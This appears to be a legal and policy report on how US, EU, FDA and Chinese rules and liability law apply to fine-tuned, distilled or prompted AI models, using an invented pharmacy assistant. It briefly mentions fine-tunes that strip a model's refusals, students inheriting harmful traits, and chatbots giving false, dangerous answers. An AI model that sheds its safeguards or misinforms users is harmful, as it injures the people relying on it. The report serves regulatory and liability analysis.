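SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they decide when a modification is large enough to need a new report. They could base that decision on compute, test results or something else.

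A separate California rule may matter more to ordinary companies. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53*, developers must publish documentation about their training data before they make available to Californians a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. The digest includes no compute threshold for this duty.

### New York removed distillation

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally also covered some distilled models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

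Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaces the original text with definitions nearly identical to California's and drops the distillation rule and the cost thresholds. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

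Lawmakers said little publicly about why they included distillation. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a post from the day the bill was introduced, calls its inclusion the biggest difference from similar earlier bills. The bill's author, Assembly member Alex Bores, apparently had China in mind. An automated summary of an interview with him, Spoken Goods' *Meet the politician the AI industry is trying to stop*, links the rule to Chinese companies using distillation to get around chip export limits.

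The reason for removing the distillation rule is only slightly clearer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendments could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states, and California's law has no corresponding distillation rule. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports a less favorable explanation from Bores, who said AI industry leaders had funded a $100 million advertising campaign against him, which he took as a message to the governor. Both explanations concern the amendments as a whole, not the distillation rule specifically.

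The original rule might have missed many student models anyway. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on the training that turned its base model into R1, so fine-tuning a student on R1's answers would cost far less than $5 million. The bill did not make clear whether the cost of the student's starting weights would also count. It also defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that gives a smaller model similar or equivalent capabilities. A company could have argued that this definition excluded students that learned only one skill or were trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader.

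Under the amended law, a small model distilled from a frontier model is not itself a frontier model unless its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations, because the definition doesn't include the teacher model's compute. Federal politicians have concentrated on protecting teacher models. In April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would allow sanctions on foreign entities that extract American models' capabilities, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

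New York also dropped a test for when developers are responsible for harm by other people. The original bill, New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means. This test could have mattered when someone removed the safeguards from an open-weight model. The amended law leaves large developers free to argue that somebody else was responsible.

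Under New York's RAISE Act, the original developer may still have to report a serious incident that involves a modified copy of its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the terms on which Governor Hochul signed the act. They allow a developer to explain in its report how little it knows about an incident when an unaffiliated third party modified the model. That implies a duty to report, but the reporting section of the amended law doesn't repeat this provision.

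### Colorado looks at the purpose

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before companies had to comply. The 2024 Act covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, medical care and similar matters (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It treated a deliberate change as an "intentional and substantial modification" if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

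The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the phrase but redefines it as a deliberate change that materially alters a system's "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use". A company becomes a developer if such a change, made by any method, turns an automated decision-making system into one that materially influences an important decision about a person. A software firm could write a prompt that makes a general assistant rank job applicants, sell the result to shops and become a developer without training anything. It would have to tell its customers about the tool's intended uses, known limitations and, as far as it knows, the kinds of data used in training.

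In Colorado, a retailer that builds the same tool only for its own hiring would be a deployer but not a developer, because the law exempts systems for internal use. It would have to notify applicants that it uses the tool, explain a rejection within 30 days, let applicants correct wrong data, and offer human review where this is commercially reasonable. In the EU, the retailer would take on a provider's duties.

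When an unaffiliated company changes a system's use, the earlier developer no longer counts as its developer. Makers of general assistants are also exempt from the law if they don't market or configure the assistant for important decisions and their usage policy forbids such use.

A change can alter a system's behaviour without altering its use. For example, a vendor might retrain its ranking tool or change the default cut-off score. Under Colorado law, this is a "material update" if the vendor knows, or should know, that the change is likely to materially affect relevant outputs or performance. The vendor must notify its customers, but nobody's role changes. The rule doesn't apply to a retailer that adjusts the cut-off itself, though the retailer must keep records that show it complied with the law.

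Colorado also changed how developers and deployers share responsibility for unlawful discrimination. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the 2024 Act made liability joint and several, so either company could owe the full amount, while the new rules divide it by relative fault. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. A contract generally can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

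### Medical devices can get updates approved in advance

Colorado's law exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. A device maker may need new FDA authorisation for a significant change, which is awkward for a model that is regularly retrained to improve it. To address this, the FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan together with the original application. It issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) summarises the December version.

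The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The table applies them to an invented company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model to flag possible bleeding in brain scans.

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain every three months on scans from newly added hospitals, with the same purpose and the same types of patient |
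| How the company will develop, test and release them | Test each version on 2,000 scans kept out of training. It must find at least 92% of bleeds overall and 90% on each type of scanner, with false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy scans |
| Their likely impact | Retraining could make the model miss bleeds on older scanners, so the company tests each type separately and keeps the previous version ready |

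Suppose the first retrained version finds 93% of bleeds overall and at least 91% on every type of scanner, with false alarms on 7% of healthy scans. The company can release it without another application. The second version finds 95% overall but only 86% on one older scanner, so the company can't release it under the plan. Adding tumour detection would fall outside the plan and would probably require a new application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

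This approach measures the model's behaviour directly, at least on the chosen tests. It suits a tool with one job and a clear definition of success. A plan is harder to write for a model that also drafts reports and talks to patients, because retraining could affect answers that nobody thought to test. If a company relies on a commercial API and the supplier retires the base model, the switch to a new one is covered only if the plan described it.

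### China has two ways to file

China's interim measures for generative AI have applied since August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exclude research and internal use (Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023)). If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

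The procedure depends on whose model the service uses. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, distinguishes filing from registration. For a filing, the provincial internet regulator forwards the application to the national one. Local regulators handle registration, which is for services that directly call an already filed model through an API or by other means. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* says such services will probably need only registration.

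Companies have used registration, the lighter procedure, less often than filing. By November 1, 2025, they had filed 611 services and registered 306 applications or functions, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). Four months earlier, the figures were 439 and 233, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

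A company that trains its own model for a public service of this kind needs the full filing. A service that adds only a system prompt or document store still calls the filed model directly. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. A company that downloads a filed model, fine-tunes it and runs the new weights is arguably no longer calling the filed model, and it is safer to assume it needs its own filing. Fine-tuning through the original provider's API falls between these two cases, because the provider still runs the model but the weights are no longer the ones it filed.

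Han Kun Law Offices (2023) warned that a company could count as a provider of generative AI under the rules even if it offers its service to the public through another company's API. So could a company that sells only to businesses, if those businesses use its product to serve the public, for instance in a customer service chatbot.

### Comparing the triggers

The table shows what can give a company duties after it modifies a model or system.

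| Trigger | California and New York | Colorado | FDA | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | No | No | No |
| Origin in a covered model | No, since New York dropped its distillation rule | No | A change to an authorised device may need approval | Direct use of a filed model allows the lighter procedure |
| Purpose | No | Yes, if the system influences important decisions | Yes, a new medical purpose usually needs approval | Yes, if the service is public and could influence opinion |
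| Foreseeable risk | Affects what developers must manage, not who is covered | Was the test in the 2024 Act, but no longer is | Part of the plan's impact assessment | Part of the security assessment, not a separate trigger |
| Access to weights | No | No | No | Not by name, but running fine-tuned weights probably requires a full filing |

Only China's rules distinguish between companies roughly by how much they change the model, but a company doesn't have to file until it serves the public. The FDA comes closest to regulating changes in a model's behaviour, but only for medical devices.

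The differences matter most for a small fine-tune that removes a model's refusals. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model this way on a few thousand examples and offers it as a public chatbot. The company would use far too little compute to count as a frontier developer in California or New York, and Colorado's law wouldn't apply unless the chatbot influenced important decisions about people. In China, the company would probably have to pass a security assessment and file the model before launch.

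## Who pays when an adapted model causes harm?

Regulators enforce the duties in laws such as the EU AI Act, and any fines go to public funds. Someone harmed by a model has to claim compensation separately, and the company that has to pay isn't always the one with the regulatory duties. A company that fine-tunes a model using a tiny fraction of the compute that went into training it won't normally become the model's provider under the Act, but it may still owe an injured customer the full cost of the injury.

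Suppose a pharmacy chain offers an app with an assistant built on another company's model. A customer asks whether it's safe to take a certain painkiller with their blood thinner. The assistant says yes, and the customer ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

### What the customer would have to prove

The customer could claim that the pharmacy was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the injury. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution and

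B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of that loss. Say it costs €2,000 to ask the assistant 500 questions about medicines before release, and this cuts the yearly chance of a €1 million injury by 1.5 percentage points. Then P × L is €15,000, and the pharmacy should have run the test. Courts rarely have such figures, but they often weigh the same things.

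In a claim for a defective product, the customer has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, however careful the company was. A pharmacy that tested its assistant thoroughly could therefore defeat a negligence claim but still be liable for a defective product.

Both claims require causation. This is awkward for language models, because the original model might sometimes have given the same wrong answer. If it does so with probability p₀ and the adapted version does so with a higher probability p₁, the share of the adapted version's wrong answers that the adaptation caused is roughly

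(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the adaptation raised the error rate from 1% to 20%, it accounts for 95% of the errors. If it raised the rate from 1% to 1.5%, it accounts for a third of them, and the customer would struggle to show that the adaptation was more likely than not to blame. Some courts have reasoned this way about people exposed to toxic substances. The calculation matters most in a claim against whoever made the adaptation. In a claim against the pharmacy for the whole assistant, it makes little difference which part went wrong.

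To prove negligent misrepresentation, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly told them something untrue, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known chatbot case is about misrepresentation. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

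Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the right answer on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

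The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal didn't determine how the chatbot worked or why it got the policy wrong, and it didn't need to, because Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. The airline would have owed Moffatt the same amount whether the error came from an instruction, a document or the software itself.

### When the model comes from another company

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is closer to the problem of a product with several makers. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with characters on its app, Character.AI. She also sued Google, arguing in part that it was liable as a component maker because it had supplied technology for the underlying model.

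In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue, including the component claim against Google. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. The ruling decided only that the claims were strong enough to go forward, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court tested the evidence. Google was also allegedly much more involved than a developer that only sells access through an API, so the same argument might fail against such a developer.

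### The new EU rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December.

Software now counts as a product under the directive, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Pure financial loss and discrimination don't qualify by themselves, so Moffatt would have had to rely on other laws, as would a job applicant unfairly rejected by a ranking tool.

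The pharmacy's customer has a physical injury, but the pharmacy could argue that its assistant's answer is just information, which is not a product according to the European Union's explanatory recitals. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a case under the old rules, the Court of Justice held that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

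The customer can reply that a newspaper prints words somebody wrote, whereas the assistant produced its answer by running software. Under the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The customer's argument looks stronger, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

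If the assistant counts as defective, the customer can choose whom to sue. The pharmacy is liable as a manufacturer because it offers the app under its own name, even if a contractor built it. The model's developer is liable too if the model was itself defective and made the app defective. Each can owe the full amount, and whoever pays can try to recover some of it from the other. If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

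A digital service can be a component if the product needs it for one of its functions. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. If a firm supplies the pharmacy with a constantly updated database of drug interactions, that service might also be a component, although a leaflet on its own would be information.

### Modifying someone else's product

Under the directive, a company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If product safety rules set a threshold for "substantial", that threshold applies. Otherwise, the modification must meet two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or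 increase the risk. This fallback test doesn't depend on compute, so a fine-tune on a few thousand examples could qualify.

The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This is much easier to prove for a refurbished phone with a new screen and a faulty battery than for a fine-tuned model, because even a small adapter can influence every answer. The modifier's best evidence would be that the model gives the same wrong answer about as often without the adapter.

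Liability also depends on whether the manufacturer still controls the product. A manufacturer keeps control if it can still supply updates or if it authorises someone else's modification. A provider that runs a fine-tuning service meets both conditions, so the tuned model arguably stays within its control. If so, the provider could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after it released the original model. Its customer might fall outside the rule on modifiers but would usually still be the manufacturer of its own app.

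The position is less clear for open-weight models. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of other components merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A licence that expressly permits modification goes further, but a developer that doesn't know about a particular fine-tune hardly controls it in the ordinary sense.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. So if the pharmacy used a model from a university project, it might have nobody to share the cost with. It is doubtful whether the exemption covers open-weight models from large companies, which may release them for commercial reasons or restrict what users can do with them.

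### Disclosure and presumptions

An injured customer can't normally see the system prompt, the document store or the training data. Under the directive, a customer with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose what it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents and present them in a form others can understand.

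The court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A customer could therefore use a breach of safety regulation to establish a defect, for example if the law required a system to keep logs and it had no means of doing so.

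A further presumption applies in complex cases. If the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the customer only has to show that it is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. Researchers reported in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and in 2025 that student models can pick up traits from unrelated text, so it would be hard to present either as an unknown risk. Countries can limit this defence. Finland excludes it altogether, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

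### How far countries have got

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Slovakia has since finished transposing the directive, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October and that the law takes effect on 9 December. That brings the total to at least five countries. Wolf Theiss' tracker, which covers central and south-eastern Europe, shows that Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills in late November.

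The delay matters because a person can't normally rely on a directive directly against a private company. Until a country implements the directive, customers there mostly depend on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. Bulgaria's draft law would cover the period of delay by applying retroactively.

Even in countries that are ready, the old rules still cover products already on the market. A chatbot that the pharmacy launched in November 2026 would stay under them until somebody substantially modified it, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

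The EU has no matching law for negligence claims about AI. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in use. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing.

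### American proposals

In the United States, liability for products is mostly a matter of state law. Congress has considered several changes but adopted none.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems, mainly against developers. A company that deploys a system could be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or deliberately misusing it. This resembles the EU's rule on modifiers.

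Senator Cynthia Lummis' RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. The professional would remain responsible for using the system with care. This arrangement makes more sense for a doctor who checks an answer than for a customer who gets one directly from an app.

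The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Its effect on adapted models would depend heavily on whether someone who fine-tunes a model counts as its developer. If not, the original developer could have to pay for harm caused by behaviour that another company introduced.

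### One wrong answer, four causes

The pharmacy's assistant could have given its dangerous answer for any of these reasons:

- **A bad instruction.** The pharmacy's system prompt told the assistant to reassure customers and not to send them to a pharmacist unless they asked.
- **An outdated document.** The assistant retrieved last year's leaflet for the painkiller, which lacked a new warning about blood thinners.
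- **A fine-tune with side effects.** The pharmacy tuned the model on thousands of friendly customer chats, and it became less likely to warn people about risks.
- **A trait from a teacher.** A software firm supplied the pharmacy with a small model that it had distilled from a larger one. The larger model tended to play down risks, and the student picked this up from examples that had nothing to do with medicines.

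| Cause | Who could foresee it? | Who could test for it? | Who could correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction | The pharmacy | The pharmacy, by asking questions about medicines before release | The pharmacy, within minutes |
| Outdated document | The pharmacy and any firm that supplies its documents | Either, by comparing the store with current leaflets | Either, by replacing every copy |
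| Fine-tune with side effects | The pharmacy, and the provider of any fine-tuning service it used | The pharmacy, by comparing answers before and after; the provider could also inspect activations | The pharmacy, by going back to the original model or retraining |
| Trait from a teacher | The software firm, at least as a general risk | The firm or the pharmacy, by questioning the student; tracing the source also takes the teacher and the training examples | The firm, by retraining the student or replacing it |

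Under the EU directive, the customer would probably have a claim against the pharmacy in all four cases and wouldn't have to find out which one had happened. The cause mainly affects who else is liable and whether the pharmacy can get its money back.

If the bad instruction caused the harm, the pharmacy would probably bear the whole cost. A component's maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The pharmacy could reply that a safe model should warn about a dangerous combination whatever its instructions, but that's hard to argue if the model gives the warning under any sensible prompt.

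It is almost as clear that the pharmacy pays when the leaflet is outdated. A pharmacy knows that leaflets change, and it can't count on the model to catch the error. In Lai and Huang's tests, models often repeated a false passage even when they could answer correctly without it. If another firm had promised to keep the documents current, the pharmacy could try to recover the cost from that firm.

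Liability for the fine-tune is harder to assign. The pharmacy chose the examples and could easily have tested the model before and after training. But a provider that trained the model on its own computers may have been better able to detect the problem. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues could detect bad training data from a model's activations before misalignment tests showed a problem. The provider might therefore share the liability, especially if it knew of the problem and didn't warn its customers.

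The software firm is liable for the inherited trait alongside the pharmacy, as the maker of a defective component. The teacher's developer probably isn't liable as a component maker, because the firm used only the teacher's outputs and the app contains none of its weights. A negligence claim against the developer would also be weak if the developer didn't know about the student, and weaker if its terms prohibited the distillation.

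The pharmacy and the firm didn't need to know about subliminal learning to prevent the injury. They could have discovered the dangerous answer by asking the student model about common drug combinations. So it's reasonable to expect a company to test for harms its product could plausibly cause, even if it can't predict how they would arise.

### Should a deeper intervention mean more responsibility?

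There is a serious case for placing more of the cost on whoever changes a model more deeply. New weights affect every request and are harder for others to inspect than a prompt. They can also invalidate the original developer's safety tests, which were run on different weights. If fine-tuners knew they would pay for side effects, they would have a strong reason to test for them, and the original developer wouldn't have to insure against changes it never saw.

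One reply is that changing a model more deeply doesn't necessarily give a company more control over it. A customer of a fine-tuning API has changed the weights but may be unable to inspect or even keep them, while the provider can withdraw the model at any time. Someone who writes only a prompt can stop a dangerous behaviour immediately. A company that could have stopped the harm and didn't has a weak excuse, whichever method of adaptation it used.

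Another answer is to assign responsibility according to what the model is used for. In the example, the largest risk comes from the pharmacy's decision to let an assistant answer questions about medicines without a pharmacist involved. The pharmacy made that decision before anyone wrote a prompt or fine-tuned the model. The same fine-tuned model would be far less dangerous in an app that recommends shampoo.

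The original developer knows most about the model's training and known faults, and the pharmacy knows most about its customers. Legal economists, following Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), often argue that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. In the four cases that is usually the pharmacy, or the software firm for the student model, and the ranking doesn't follow how deeply each model was adapted. But if the developer knew that its model understated drug risks and told nobody, a one-line warning from the developer would have been cheaper than anything its customers could do.

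Depth of adaptation still matters despite these replies. Someone who changes a model's weights has a reason to repeat tests that a prompt writer might reasonably skip. But depth is more useful for judging how much testing to expect than for deciding who should pay.

### How contracts move the cost

Under the directive, a contract can't limit what an injured person can claim, but it can move the cost between companies. Suppose a court awards the customer €200,000, the pharmacy pays, and half the fault is traced to the model. The pharmacy would want €100,000 back from the developer. In 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms generally capped each company's liability at what a business had paid it over the previous 12 months. If the pharmacy had paid the developer €30,000 in that time, it would get back at most €30,000 under such a cap, unless national law overrode it.

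Under the directive, if a manufacturer agrees not to recover costs from a small or very small company that supplied a defective software component, that agreement is binding. A pharmacy that signed such an agreement with the software firm would itself have to pay for harm caused by the inherited trait.

Providers also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover certain claims by third parties. Most concern intellectual property, such as a claim that the model's output copied a book, so they wouldn't cover the customer's injury. Even for copyright, adapting the model can remove the protection. These examples are from 2025, and providers often revise their terms, so a company should keep a copy of the version it agreed to.

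| Provider | Effect of adaptation on the indemnity |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excludes claims caused by the customer's modifications, its data, or combining the service with other technology |
| OpenAI | Excludes claims caused by others' modifications; cover for outputs also requires the right to use any fine-tuning files |
| Microsoft, for Azure's OpenAI models | Requires the right to use any data that customised the model, along with measures such as specified filters and tests |

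Microsoft's legal protection can extend to customised models, but customers must test their product for copied material, keep the results, and give them to Microsoft if someone makes a claim.

Usage policies shift the cost less directly. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a qualified professional to review certain health advice before it reached consumers. OpenAI's policy prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. If the pharmacy let its assistant answer without a professional involved, it may have broken such a policy and lost contractual protection. The breach would also help the customer's negligence claim, because it suggests the pharmacy had been warned.

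Licences for open-weight models usually leave the cost of harm with the user. DeepSeek supplies R1 under the MIT licence, without any warranty. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI uses for gpt-oss, requires people who distribute modified files to state that they changed them. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. A pharmacy that tuned Llama might therefore have to pay Meta's costs from such a claim as well as its own.

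Some licences also cover distilled students, even though a student contains none of the teacher's weights. Google's terms for Gemma 3 count a model as a derivative if it was trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma, and they require anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the restrictions on its use.

### Records that could show the cause

To recover money from a supplier, the pharmacy has to prove what went wrong. For every adaptation method, it needs a record of the customer's question, the answer, the time, the exact model version and the settings used to choose tokens. The other records it needs depend on the method.

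| Method | What to keep | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Every version of the system prompt, with its author, approval and dates of use | Which instructions the model received |
| Retrieval | Dated snapshots of the documents, the passages retrieved for each answer, and the search settings | Whether the store was out of date, the search missed the right passage, or the model ignored it |
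| Fine-tuning | Training examples, original weights or version, training settings, the tuned weights or adapter, and tests from before and after | Whether the behaviour appeared during tuning |
| Distillation | The teacher's identity, version and prompt, the student's starting weights, all generated examples, and the rules for filtering them | Whether the trait came from the teacher, the student's original model or the selection of examples |

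With these, an investigator can replay the customer's question many times and change one part of the system at a time. Suppose the full system gives the dangerous answer 180 times in 1,000. Using the current leaflet lowers that to 176, while detaching the fine-tuned adapter instead lowers it to 9. By the earlier formula, the adapter accounts for about 95% of the dangerous answers and the old leaflet for about 2%. The pharmacy would know that replacing the leaflet wouldn't solve the problem.

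The directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and for up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. Few commercial models stay available for that long, so the pharmacy should run these tests soon after an incident and save the results. It can't simply keep every conversation, because questions about medicines reveal people's health, and EU privacy law restricts how long a company can store such data.

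The records will often be spread across several companies. The pharmacy has its prompts and documents, but a fine-tuning provider may hold the only copy of the tuned weights, and the software firm may be the only one that knows which teacher model it used. The pharmacy should secure access to these records in its contracts from the start, because it may be suing the companies that hold them if something goes wrong.
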